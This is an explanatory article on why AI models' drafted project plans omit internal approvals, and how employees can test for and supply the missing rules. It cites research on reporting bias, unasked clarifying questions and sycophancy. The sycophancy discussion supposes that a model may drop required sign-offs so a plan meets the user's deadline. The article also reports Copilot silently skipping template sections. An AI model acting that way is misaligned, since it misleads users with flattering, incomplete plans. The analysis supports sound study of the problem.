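If the invented firm's rules require a board to approve this change, a plan that omits the approval is wrong, even if there is a strong case for abolishing the board. The engineer who controls access to the order system will refuse to connect the tool without the approval, and the launch will be delayed at least until the board's next meeting. An assistant asked about the omission might reply that modern teams prefer peer review. That could be good advice for the head of IT, who can change the rules, but it doesn't help a project manager who has to follow them.

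The project manager can still reduce the wait within the rules. The team could test early to lower the risk rating, or finish the request on Friday instead of Monday afternoon. It could also ask whether a smaller change, such as read-only access to one table of orders, would qualify for a faster route. Learning the approval process well may also help. In DORA's survey, respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers, though this too is a correlation.

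The opposite mistake is to include a board in the plan when the firm doesn't have one. An assistant told to "include change approval" may add a weekly board meeting because many published procedures have one. If the firm uses peer review and automated tests instead, the plan would include a 5.5-day wait for a meeting that never takes place, and might still omit the colleague who has to approve the change.

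## Why public text says little about internal approvals

An assistant that adds a weekly board meeting to the plan of a firm with no board has probably picked up the habit from public text. A language model learns by predicting words in an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the public web. If that writing rarely mentions internal approvals, the model has few examples to learn from. Four explanations could account for such a shortage:

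- Secrecy: firms keep their approval tables, forms and review records private.
- Reporting bias: writers tend to mention the unusual and leave the routine unsaid.
- Tacit knowledge: people know how to get a decision but have never written it down, even inside the firm.
- Generic writing: public project plans are mostly templates, tutorials and success stories for any reader, so they can't name one firm's approvers.

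All four explanations could be true at once, but they apply to different parts of a sign-off chain and need different remedies. For example, an employee can show an assistant a private document, but not a rule that nobody has written down.

### Approval tables that firms keep private

Firms have good reasons to keep their approval rules and completed reviews secret. From the invented firm's delegation of authority, a criminal could learn whose approval to fake, and a supplier could learn that a quote of $49,500 never reaches the finance director. Completed reviews are even more sensitive, because a security assessment can list weaknesses that an attacker could use.

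No known study has counted how many firms publish their approval tables. Organisations with less freedom to keep secrets seem to publish more, as we would expect if secrecy helps keep approval rules out of public text. Many of the most detailed published limits come from public bodies such as Minnesota State and the US Postal Service. Among private companies, even GitLab keeps its approval table outside its handbook, though Sourcegraph's handbook gives a spending threshold and lists the approvers.

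Secrecy can explain why a model lacks information about one firm's approval thresholds, but it doesn't explain well why a plan leaves out contract review, because a model can learn from public text that lawyers read contracts.

### Routine steps that writers skip

Reporting bias could affect even the steps that every firm has. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used the term for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They compared word counts from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006:

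| More common in the text | Mentions | Less common in the text | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "murdered" | 2,843,529 | "breathed" | 725,034 |
| "was late" | 368,922 | "was on time" | 23,997 |
| Plane crash or accident | 603,933 | Motorcycle crash or accident | 269,158 |

In 2006, the United States had 83 plane crashes and more than 100,000 motorcycle crashes. A program that judged how common each was by word counts would wrongly conclude that plane crashes were more common.

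Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People also prefer to write about what interests them. Both tendencies could keep approvals out of accounts of projects. A manager is more likely to describe the contract that lawyers held up for six weeks than the four they returned on time.

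Gordon and Van Durme suggest, however, that the bias varies by genre, and that people report even unsurprising facts if they value them enough. A lawyer's article about liability clauses will mention contract review, because reviewing contracts is the lawyer's job, but a marketing manager's account of a product launch may not.

Readers can also infer facts that a text never states. In one of Gordon and Van Durme's examples, "I forgot the money to buy groceries" implies that people pay for groceries. Similarly, the complaint "we couldn't start because the purchase order hadn't come through" implies that work normally waits for the order. News of failures can also reveal required steps. The Dutch fine against International Card Services became public because the company had skipped its data protection impact assessment, whereas a firm that completes one on time rarely makes the news.

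### How models handle what people leave unsaid

Researchers have tested whether language models inherit this bias, mostly with simple physical facts. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked people how often 521 common objects appear in each of 11 colours and compared the answers with text. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" occurs more than four times as often as "yellow banana", because few writers mention that a banana is yellow. Writers put a colour word before an object's name in 5.6% of mentions when the object has one typical colour, compared with 20.3% when it can be any colour, as cars can.

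The models of the time repeated the distortion. For objects with one typical colour, the best model named the right colour 42.9% of the time. Choosing the colour that occurs most often beside the object's name in Google Books would have scored 43.9%.

Larger models did much better a year later. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022, a different team from the one behind DeliverBench) tested the same objects on models with up to 540 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. After seeing five worked examples, the largest version of Google's PaLM scored 64.9% across all the objects, compared with 36.3% for the word counts. On objects with one typical colour, the largest GPT-3 model scored 82.3%. These models had apparently worked out facts that their training text seldom states.

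Without any examples, however, the same PaLM model scored only 42.6%, so the result depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Liu and colleagues also compared the models with Google's books rather than with their training text, and thought it too early to generalise from colour to all visual reasoning.

Events may be harder than colours to learn from text. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested five models, which almost always rated possible events, such as "The teacher bought the laptop", as more probable than impossible ones, such as "The laptop bought the teacher". The models were less consistent in rating likely events above unlikely ones when both were possible, as with a nanny tutoring a boy and a boy tutoring a nanny. Kauf and colleagues suggest that reporting bias may be one reason, because people write too much about unlikely events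 and too little about likely ones, relative to how often they happen. They did not test models that had been further trained as assistants.

Like the example of the nanny and the boy, a plan that skips a contract review describes something possible, since a team can sign a contract that no lawyer has read. A model that rules out only the impossible may therefore accept the plan.

### Why size helped with colour but not with everything

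*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these studies, found a limit to what size can do for models that handle both images and text. These models learn from captions, and people who write captions rarely mention where things are, how many there are, what is absent, or what comes before and after. In LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images, an estimated 0.1% of captions describe a position and 0.2% describe an order in time.

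Kamath and colleagues tested 32 versions of a model trained on LAION, which differed in size and amount of training data. More computing power did not improve their scores on position or the order of events in time. It improved counting, but so slowly that the models would need several orders of magnitude more computing power to match people. Captions translated from other languages did not help either.

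Some newer commercial models did far better. OpenAI's o1 scored 97% on the before-and-after test, where guessing would score 50%. These models' developers keep the training data secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the higher scores came from size or carefully chosen data.

Kamath and colleagues give a reason why these results seem to conflict with the success of large models on colour. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so a model can learn "black" from one and apply it to the other. But the scene before a game looks nothing like the scene before an exam, so knowing one helps little with the other.

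None of these studies tested approvals, so applying their results about bananas to office procedure is an inference. It is useful because the parts of a sign-off chain differ in a similar way. Contract review involves much the same work at most firms, so a model could learn it from many scattered mentions, as it can learn the colour of a banana. The order of the steps is harder to transfer, since even GitLab and Mattermost differ on it. A model can't work out a threshold at all from what other firms have written, such as whether the invented firm's finance director takes over at $50,000 or $75,000.

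Kamath and colleagues also tried a remedy by having people write captions for 100 photographs under different instructions. With the standard instructions, 2% of the captions described an order in time and 2% described something absent. When the researchers asked for these facts, the shares rose to 44% and 52%. Asking only for counts and positions did little to increase mentions of order in time. The writers could have supplied the missing facts, but they rarely did so without a request for that specific kind of fact.

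### Practice that nobody has written down

Some knowledge about approvals may never be written down. Gordon and Van Durme describe facts that people rarely write down because they learn them from the physical world, such as the fact that you can't grab something out of reach. Office practice is different because employees could describe it but have little reason to. Everyone at the invented firm may know that the finance director ignores requests in the last week of a quarter, or that the head of security answers sooner if somebody calls first.

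No known study has measured how much of a firm's approval practice is unwritten, but there are some signs that the unwritten part matters. Code.mil lists undocumented knowledge among the things AI-generated plans often miss. In the University of Waterloo's *Project charter* procedure, project managers begin by reading documents such as the business case and lessons from similar projects, and by speaking to the sponsor and other stakeholders. They would not need these conversations if the documents were complete.

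Tacit knowledge can't explain most missing sign-offs at a firm with working controls, because an auditor will want to compare each recorded sign-off with a written rule. Firms usually don't write down how to get the decision quickly or how long it really takes, so a plan based only on the written rules is more likely to have the wrong lead time than to lack the approval. At a firm of 15 people, the rule itself may be unwritten, and a new employee learns by asking that "Maria signs off anything over a thousand."

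### Plans written for any reader

Public templates show why generic writing can't supply an organisation's missing sign-offs. The University of Wisconsin System's *Project Charter* has approval lines for the project manager and the sponsor, the senior person who backs the project. Saylor Academy's *Project Charter Template* adds a programme manager and leaves the remaining rows blank. ProjectManager.com's *Project Charter Template* includes a line for a procurement manager marked "if applicable", so whoever fills it in has to know whether it applies. Waterloo's procedure calls for "appropriate approval" of the charter without specifying who at the university must give it.

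A textbook has more room to explain approvals. Abdullah Oguz's *Project Management*, from Cleveland State University, is one that is free online. Its chapter *Project Initiation* describes formal approval of the charter itself. Once signed, the charter is an agreement between the project leader and the sponsor, and planning can begin. Oguz calls the book's template generic and notes that organisations may have their own.

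In the same book, Cleveland State University's *How Project Managers Can Utilize GenAI*, Oguz asks an AI model to draft a charter for a six-month upgrade of a company's IT infrastructure. The first draft makes an outside supplier responsible for procuring and installing the hardware, but includes no approvals. Oguz then asks for responsibilities, risks and assumptions. In the revised draft, the sponsor approves the budget and any changes to scope or resources, but nobody reviews the supplier's contract, issues a purchase order or assesses privacy. The supplier itself ensures that the systems meet the security standards. The book then suggests adding timeframes and success criteria, but does not mention the missing approvals.

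Approvals from outside the company do appear in the book's other sample prompts. One lists "obtaining permits" as a task in building an office complex, and another includes delays in regulatory approval. Permit rules are public and apply to every builder in an area, so an author can mention them without knowing the firm. This difference between external and internal approvals fits the generic-writing explanation well.

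This one charter can't show how often drafts omit sign-offs, and a charter is a high-level document that need not list every purchase order. Oguz also advises readers to attach agreements and "organizational process assets", which include a firm's own policies and procedures, and a draft based on those might have contained more of the sign-offs. But the example does show that a student could follow an entire published tutorial without encountering most of the six sign-offs.

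Kamath and colleagues found that captions written by GPT-4 had a reporting bias too, because GPT-4 had learned mainly from human writing. If plans drafted by assistants go online as examples and developers train new models on them, each generation of models could learn to leave out the same internal sign-offs.

It is harder to tell how often success stories mention approvals, because no known study has sampled them to find out. IT Revolution's account of the restaurant chain Wendy's mentions the company's approval board, but as an obstacle the company overcame. A model trained on many such stories might associate good teams with avoiding boards.

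### The chains that governments publish

Some public documents name almost the whole chain. The California Department of Technology's *Project Delivery Lifecycle Workbook Chapters 1-4* is a set of forms for state bodies that want to build or buy a generative AI system. The process is still a pilot. Before a project starts, the applicant has to name the lead budget officer, the lead procurement official and the lead information security officer, along with the sponsor and the project manager. Set beside the revised charter from the textbook, the workbook covers far more:

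| Sign-off | AI-drafted charter in the textbook | California's workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Budget approval | The sponsor approves the budget | Lead budget officer, source of funding and the body's cost delegation tier |
| Contract review | None | Contract manager and vendor manager, and whether negotiations are complete, but no lawyer |
| Purchase order | None | Lead procurement official and purchasing authority tier, but no order |
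| Security assessment | The supplier meets the security standards | Lead information security officer and the project's risk level |
| Privacy assessment | None | Whether the body has completed its privacy assessments |
| Change approval | The operations lead helps to plan downtime | Four signatures for each version, but no approval to change a live system |

The four signatures come from the department's chief information officer, its executive sponsor, the agency's information officer and the state's chief information officer. They have to sign for the first usable version and again for each later one.

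The workbook still has two gaps that would matter in a plan for a private firm. A team could complete every question without naming a lawyer or booking a change-advisory board. The workbook is also a blank form, so a model trained on it would learn that a project needs a lead budget officer, but not who holds the post in any department. The applicant has to follow links to other state documents to find the limits behind each delegation tier.

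The California Department of Technology also publishes *Ideation*, a one-page checklist for the earliest stage of a project. It covers the source of funding, the procurement method and legal constraints, but no approver or sign-off. The checklist probably omits these because it is meant to help a team shape an idea, and its readers will come to the approvals later. The department isn't keeping the approvals secret, since it has put them online in the workbook. A plan drafted by an assistant often resembles the checklist more than the workbook.

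### What nobody has counted

No known study has directly measured how much of the text that trains language models describes internal approvals. One could begin as Kamath and colleagues did with captions, by searching for keywords and then checking a sample by hand. Keywords for counting appeared in 8.8% of LAION's captions, but after reading a sample the researchers estimated that only 1.7% described a count. A search for "purchase order" would similarly find advertisements for accounting software and blank invoice forms, few of which explain who has to approve the order.

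Private business documents sometimes become public through lawsuits, investigations or financial regulation. Hundreds of thousands of emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, are online because a US regulator released them during an investigation. These emails could contain the everyday requests and reminders that handbooks leave out. But they come from one company a generation ago, and its controls are a poor model for other companies.

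US public companies must also file certain important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission. A filed contract shows who signed it, but not who reviewed it first or how long the review took. Contracts for routine purchases, such as a $60,000 analytics tool, would rarely be important enough to file. No known study has searched either kind of document for sign-offs, so it is unknown how much information about approvals they contain.

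### Which gap the evidence supports

A model can learn the generic steps from public text. GitLab's handbook, the GDPR, several universities' change rules and California's workbook together cover all six sign-offs. These documents may be a tiny share of all public writing, and reporting bias may make the steps even rarer in ordinary accounts of projects. The colour studies suggest that a large model can learn a fact despite this rarity, at least when the fact is the same everywhere.

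Making a model larger or training it on more public text would not give it the invented firm's unpublished details, such as its approval thresholds, its finance director's name or the Monday cut-off for its change-advisory board. The model may instead have learned another organisation's rule. An assistant that gives $50,000 as the threshold for a vice president's approval could be repeating Sourcegraph's handbook.

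The shortage of public text is therefore a good explanation for a wrong or missing threshold, but it doesn't explain well why a plan would omit contract review entirely. Contract review probably appeared many times in the assistant's training data, so the assistant may have learned the step but left it out.

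## Why an assistant leaves out steps it knows

A direct question can show whether an assistant has learned a step. Suppose it leaves contract review out of the 30-day plan but mentions it when the employee asks which approvals the project needs. The assistant had the information and didn't use it, so the shortage of public text about approvals can't be the whole explanation.

At least three causes are possible, and all of them could affect the same draft. Employees may no longer think about sign-offs and so leave them out of their requests. The assistant may make an assumption about them instead of asking. Its training may also favour short, agreeable plans that fit the date the employee wanted.

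### An early exercise with a scope document

A small exercise shows how much a direct question can bring out of an assistant. In *An Empirical Study Comparing ChatGPT to Project Managers*, Boudreau (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 a nine-page scope statement (a document that sets out what a project will deliver) and asked it to list any errors or omissions. The statement came from a real project to install Microsoft Dynamics business software at a non-profit. The project had run late and over budget, so the document probably had faults.

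ChatGPT listed 20 errors or omissions in about 15 seconds, and Boudreau reports that all 20 were valid. Twelve postgraduate project management students took just over an hour each on average and found about five of those 20. Together, they also found six that ChatGPT had missed. A specialised assistant from the Project Management Institute received the same instructions but only suggested activities that might help a project manager find errors.

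The exercise is now mainly of historical interest. It used one document, a very old model and no experienced project managers, and Boudreau calls it preliminary. He doesn't say how many of the 20 items concerned approvals. ChatGPT didn't write a scope statement, so the exercise doesn't show whether it would have made the omissions it found.

### Rules that run on autopilot

People who know their firm's rules well may be especially likely to leave them out of a request. In *U-Define*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a planning tool that lets users type strict rules a plan must follow and looser preferences. Six professionals each tried it on a task from their own work, in a session of about an hour that included interviews. One, a construction superintendent with 32 years' experience, scheduled the phases of a building project.

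All six users struggled to gather and enter the rules their tasks required. They had followed many of these rules so often that they did so on "autopilot", and they couldn't recall them all when typing them in. Four assumed that the tool would share their professional background, but it often didn't. It interpreted "one year" as twelve months when a university programme manager meant a nine-month academic year. It also gave an interior designer a full week to install a toilet, which normally takes a day.

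The rules people did remember included "no work may begin before permits are approved", which works much like a sign-off, so people can state an approval when a tool asks them for strict rules. But a building permit comes from outside the firm and can take a month, which makes it hard to forget. An employee who has bought ten software tools may leave out legal review because they send each contract to the legal team without thinking of it as a step. A new employee may leave it out because they have never heard of it. The assistant can't tell which employee it is helping, because both ask only for a rollout plan.

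Lee and colleagues recruited only six professionals, through university mailing lists and personal contacts. They did not count how many approvals the professionals forgot or how many the tool would have added unprompted.

### Guessing instead of asking

An assistant could ask about what a request leaves out, but *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) explains why it may not notice that it needs to. An ambiguous request has several possible meanings, and the wording usually shows this. An underspecified request has a clear meaning but lacks facts that the answer depends on, and nothing in the wording points to the gap. "Draft a rollout plan for our analytics tool" is underspecified. A model can fill in the missing facts without saying so, and an assumption it makes early on affects everything that follows. In the 30-day plan, setup falls on day 6 because the model assumed that nobody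 has to approve the purchase, and all the later dates depend on that.

AI models guess some kinds of unstated requirements better than others. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 requirements across three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products). They wrote prompts that stated only half of the requirements for a task, then checked whether the models met the others anyway. The models reliably met an unstated requirement, meaning at least 98% of the time, in 41.1% of cases. That figure was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for requirements that apply only under certain conditions.

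A visa reminder is a conditional requirement because it applies only to international trips. Most sign-offs are conditional too. A purchase order may depend on the price, and a data protection impact assessment depends on the data. If workplace plans resemble travel advice in this respect, sign-offs are among the requirements that models are most likely to miss. However, the models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

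Newer models still seem to ask few questions. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from research questions and gave them to three agents that search for sources and write long reports. One of the agents used GPT-5.4. When a question had lost its scope, its technical terms and the user's preferences, as far as it contained them, that agent responded as follows:

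| Set of questions | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
| DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |

When only the scope, such as the period or the country, was missing, the GPT-5.4 agent asked in less than 2% of cases. The other two agents almost never asked.

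With all these details missing, the GPT-5.4 agent scored 26% to 65% lower on meeting the user's original needs, depending on the set of questions, but its citations supported its claims about as well as before. A user would have received a well-sourced report on a somewhat different question, much as the employee received a tidy plan that left out the firm's approvals.

In three of four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of the gap, possibly because those questions were harder to guess. A written assumption would still be useful in a project plan, because a reviewer who reads "assumes no internal approvals" knows what to correct.

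*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) offers the closest parallel to an assistant that can name sign-offs but doesn't volunteer them. Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?" (several films have that character). When they asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones fairly well, often identifying 60–80% of them. When they simply asked the question, even the models most likely to request clarification did so only about 5% of the time.

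The models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success may come from answering "ambiguous" too often. All ten are older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Background passages made the models even less likely to ask. If project documents have the same effect, an employee who attaches a long brief may get fewer questions about approvals, even if the brief never mentions them.

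Developers can train models to ask better questions. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, hid details of image requests from a small model, Qwen3-8B, and rewarded it for recovering them from a simulated user. They then tested it with 76 people in 456 sessions. The trained model helped people match a reference image more closely, with fewer questions and in less time. The researchers define the value of a question by how much the answer is likely to improve the result:

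value of a question = expected quality after the answer − expected quality without asking

By that measure, "Which approvals does your firm require?" is a much better question for the employee with the analytics tool than "How many training sessions do you want?", because the approvals could move the launch by weeks, while the number of sessions might move it by a day.

Assistants may omit sign-offs because they guess instead of asking. This hypothesis fits their behaviour in several other tasks, but none of these studies of missing details and clarifying questions tested workplace plans.

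### Plans that fit the requested date

Suppose the employee asks for a launch within 30 working days. A plan with realistic time for all six sign-offs would miss that date. To avoid disappointing the employee, the assistant might leave some out so that the plan fits. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy.

Many researchers blame a stage of training that uses human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Developers then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If the people who made the comparisons liked plans that met the requested date, the assistant could learn to write such plans whether or not they were realistic.

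Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this kind of training increases sycophancy. In an idealised version, it changes the probability of each response like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

β is the strength of the training, and the new probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. Suppose a model writes a 30-day plan half the time and a longer, realistic plan the other half. If the reward model scores the 30-day plan one point higher and β is 1, the odds of a 30-day plan rise from 1:1 to about 2.7:1, so the model writes it 73% of the time. If the realistic plan scores one point higher instead, the share of 30-day plans falls to 27%.

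Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions with pressure from the user, such as a suggested wrong answer. They compared 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake with 64 that corrected it. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, a substantial minority. Correction scored at least as high on the rest.

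Other evidence suggests that preference training plays a smaller part. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied unstated requirements, tested three small open models after each stage of training. Across three tests of sycophancy, preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. Most of the sycophancy was already there after instruction tuning, an earlier stage in which a model learns from sample requests and responses.

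*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that such mixed findings are partly a measurement problem. A model may change its answer because the user's claim had a strong effect or because the model only weakly favored its original answer, and counting changed answers can't distinguish the two.

If instruction tuning matters more, short plans may have little to do with pleasing anyone. The sample plans used at that stage may have lacked sign-offs, and the model may have learned that good plans omit them. No known study has checked those samples for sign-offs.

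*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), which is closer to office work, reports how four models responded to flawed business premises. It distinguishes three responses: full acceptance; a weak challenge, where the model acknowledges the problem but complies anyway; and an explicit challenge, where it questions the premise before proposing a solution. The models differed consistently in how they responded. An assistant that wrote "approvals may affect this timeline" under a plan that still scheduled the launch for day 30 would be making a weak challenge.

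No known study has tested whether assistants drop sign-offs to meet a requested date, or whether people rate shorter plans higher. This hypothesis has weaker support than the one about guessing, because most of the evidence for it concerns facts and opinions rather than missing steps.

### A two-prompt test

An employee can find out in a few minutes whether an assistant lacks a sign-off or merely fails to volunteer it:

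1. List the sign-offs the project requires, using the firm's own rules.
2. Start a new conversation with no firm documents attached and any memory of earlier chats turned off. Describe the project and ask for a plan, without mentioning approvals.
3. Save the plan. Then ask in the same conversation, "Which internal approvals does this project need before work may proceed?"
4. Compare both replies with the list.

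Two measures summarise each reply:

recall = required sign-offs named ÷ all required sign-offs

precision = required sign-offs named ÷ all sign-offs named

A sign-off counts as named only if a newcomer could tell which decision the project needs. "Coordinate with IT" doesn't count.

Suppose the invented firm's employee runs the test and gets the 30-day plan, which names none of the six sign-offs. When asked the direct question, the assistant names five of the six and misses change approval. It also lists approvals by the board of directors and the human resources department, which the firm doesn't require for this project.

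| Measure | Plan | Reply to the direct question |
|---|---|---|
| Required sign-offs named | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Other sign-offs named | 0 | 2 |
| Recall | 0% | 83% |
| Precision | Undefined, because the plan names none | 5 ÷ 7 = 71% |
| Sign-offs with the firm's thresholds | 0 | 0 |

In Boudreau's exercise, ChatGPT's precision was 100%, since all 20 of its items were valid. Its recall was at most 77% (20 of 26), because the students found six more items and there may be others that everyone missed.

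The direct question strongly hints that the project needs approvals. An assistant could get high recall by listing every approval it can, so precision matters too. The employee can also ask the same question about a $300 drawing tool that holds no company data. If the assistant lists the same seven approvals, it is probably repeating a standard list.

An assistant can write a different plan each time, so one run isn't enough, but five would give a rough idea. The employee should also repeat the test when the assistant's model changes. When Yang, Shi and colleagues compared versions of the same models, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

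### What each result means for the remedy

In the invented result, recall is low in the plan but high in the reply, so the assistant can name most of the generic steps. The employee can ask for them in the original request, for example by writing "include every internal approval as a separate task".

To find out why the assistant left out the sign-offs, the employee can rerun the original request, changing one thing at a time. If sign-offs appear when the employee removes the 30-day deadline, the deadline probably led the assistant to omit them. If the assistant asks about approvals once the employee invites questions, it had been guessing about them. If sign-offs appear when the employee mentions the customer data and the live system, the original request had left out facts the assistant needed. Each version needs several runs, since a single difference could be chance.

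Other results call for other remedies:

- Low recall in both replies: the assistant may not know the steps or may not connect them with this project, so the employee should supply the list.
- High recall but low precision: someone who knows the firm's rules should remove the approvals it doesn't need.
- High recall and precision in both: the reviewer can concentrate on the order of the steps and their dates.

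Models can miss requirements when a prompt lists many of them. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but GPT-4o's rate was 85.0% when the prompt listed 19. Six sign-offs are a much shorter list, but the prompt may also contain a page of instructions about headings and tone. The employee could cut some of those instructions first, because models often get the format right without them.

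None of these changes to the request would supply the missing thresholds, which are in the firm's own approval table.

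## Giving the assistant the firm's own rules

Somebody has to give the assistant that approval table and the firm's other rules. The employee can do this in four steps: collect the documents, ask approvers about anything the documents leave out, write the rules into the request as fixed conditions, and tell the assistant to name the rule that requires each sign-off.

### Collecting the documents

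Most of the rules are in four kinds of document:

- The approval table gives the approver for each amount. The employee should also find out whether the firm counts one year of a contract or all of it.
- Intake forms show what each reviewer needs before starting. A question such as "Will the supplier hold customer data?" also shows what leads to a fuller review.
- Review calendars give the change-advisory board's meetings and cut-offs, and the dates of any change freeze.
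- Records of two or three finished projects show the order the firm really followed and how long each decision took.

The finished projects should be recent and similar to the new one in price and data. Suppose the legal team promises on its web page to reply within five working days, but its replies on the last three software contracts took 9, 14 and 22 days. A plan that allows 14 days and notes that the reply could take 22 is more realistic than one that allows five.

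Old records can also mislead. If the finance director approved a $170,000 contract last year, the chief executive may have delegated the decision, the limits may have changed since, or somebody may have broken the rules. The assistant can't tell which from the record alone, so the employee should ask before treating the approval as a precedent.

Some of this material is confidential, so the employee should use an assistant that the firm has approved for such documents. The employee should copy only the dates and approvers from old security reviews, because the reviews may list weaknesses that still exist.

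### Asking approvers what is not written

Approvers often know things that they have had no reason to write down. A short conversation with each of them could cover these questions:

- What do people most often leave out of their requests?
- How long did your last few decisions take?
- When are you unavailable, and who decides then?
- Does this project need anyone's agreement that the written rules don't mention?
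- Who else should I ask?

The last question matters because this kind of knowledge is often scattered. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent could gather it by questioning employees. The agent had to describe a table of company data, starting with only the table's name, its column names and the company's hierarchy. It usually began with junior staff. If someone mentioned a colleague who might know more, it went to that colleague next. After each answer, it updated its description, scored it and looked for gaps.

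In 864 simulations, the agent achieved 94.9% "full-knowledge recall", which Zuin and colleagues also describe as its success rate in learning everything about a table. It could often piece the facts together without speaking to the one specialist who knew them all.

However, language models played the employees, and the facts concerned data tables, not approvals. A real finance director may be too busy to answer or may not want to admit that an exception has become routine. The simulation is therefore better evidence for the method of questioning than for the success rate a firm could expect. An employee can use the same method by writing up each conversation, marking the gaps and following up on every name mentioned.

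### Writing rules as fixed conditions

Company policies often use phrases such as "significant purchases require executive approval". The assistant then has to guess which purchases are significant and which executive must approve them. It can apply a rule more reliably if the rule specifies when approval is needed, who decides and what has to wait for the decision.

*Beyond Single-Policy* (2026), a study of company chatbots, describes a suitable format. Its method breaks each policy clause into a trigger, a scope, an effect and the passage it came from, and discards any obligation that the policy's text doesn't support. Some of the invented firm's rules might look like this in a similar format:

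| Rule | When it applies | What must happen | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole contract commits the firm to over $50,000 and up to $150,000 | The finance director approves before anyone signs | Approval table, third row |
| 2 | The supplier will hold customer data | The head of security decides before anyone signs | Security intake form |
| 3 | The tool will hold customers' personal data | The operations director decides on the DPIA, or records why the firm doesn't need one, before real data goes in | Privacy procedure |
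| 4 | The project changes a live system | The change-advisory board approves before release, with requests due by 10 a.m. on Monday for Thursday's meeting | Board calendar |
| 5 | Finance receives a request in the last week of a quarter | The plan assumes no decision until the next quarter | Finance director, by phone, 5 October |

The full list would also cover contract review and the purchase order. Rule 5 came from a conversation, so its source is listed as a person and a date. A colleague who uses the list next year will know whom to ask whether the rule still applies.

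*PolicyGuard* (2026) offers some evidence that the wording of a rule matters as much as finding the right passage. It tested ways for language models to check contracts against an organisation's policies. One common search method scored 27.5–31.3 out of 100, on a measure combining precision and recall, when it gave the model one paragraph of the contract, and 36.5–38.4 when it gave the model five. Even when given the relevant text, the models kept reporting breaches that weren't there. *PolicyGuard* concludes that the main difficulty was turning ambiguous legal language into conditions that a program can verify. Contracts are harder to read than most approval tables, but an employee who rewrites "significant" as "over $150,000" removes the same kind of difficulty.

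### The request itself

The employee can then add instructions such as these to the project description and the list of rules:

> Treat the numbered rules as fixed. Do not shorten, merge or move a sign-off to meet the launch date. List each sign-off on its own line with the approver, request date, expected decision date and rule number. If firms usually require a sign-off but no rule here covers it, write "no rule found" and suggest whom to ask. Do not invent thresholds, names or lead times.

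The instruction about the launch date gives the sign-offs priority. If they don't fit into 30 working days, the plan should show a later launch. The rule numbers make the draft quicker to check, because a reviewer can look up each one. A line without a number needs a closer look, as it may come from another company's handbook.

Splitting the request into stages may help. In *A Chain-of-Thought Prompt Engineering Framework for Automated Technical Specification Generation* (2026), a team first asked Microsoft's Copilot for a complete technical specification in a single detailed prompt. The results were plausible but generic. Copilot skipped sections of the team's template without mentioning it and left its design assumptions unstated. The team then used separate prompts to create the structure, fill in the content and validate the result.

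This is one team's experience with a different kind of document, but the faults resemble those in the 30-day plan. The employee could first ask only for a list of sign-offs and the rules behind them, correct that list, and then ask for a schedule that includes every item. A missing privacy assessment is easier to notice in a six-line list than in a 40-task plan.

### Four ways to supply the rules

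Pasting the rules into the request works for a single project, but a firm that plans many projects may want something more permanent.

| Method | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pasted text | One project with a page or two of rules | Someone has to find the current rules every time |
| Reusable instruction file | A team that often plans similar projects | The file can go out of date without anyone noticing |
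| Search over company documents | A large firm with rules in many places | The search may find an old version or nothing at all |
| Formal process model | A stable process that many people use | Someone has to build the model and maintain it |

The firm's rules and standing instructions go in a file that the assistant reads at the start of each conversation. The file needs an owner who updates it when a limit or an approver changes. Otherwise, every plan the team drafts will repeat the outdated limit or approver.

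Search over company documents usually uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages related to the request and adds them to the model's input. A request for a "rollout plan" may not resemble the text of a purchasing policy, so the search can miss the policy. The employee can help by naming the documents to look for. The search may also be limited to files the employee is allowed to open. If only the finance team can open the approval table, the assistant may find no rule and draft the plan as if none existed.

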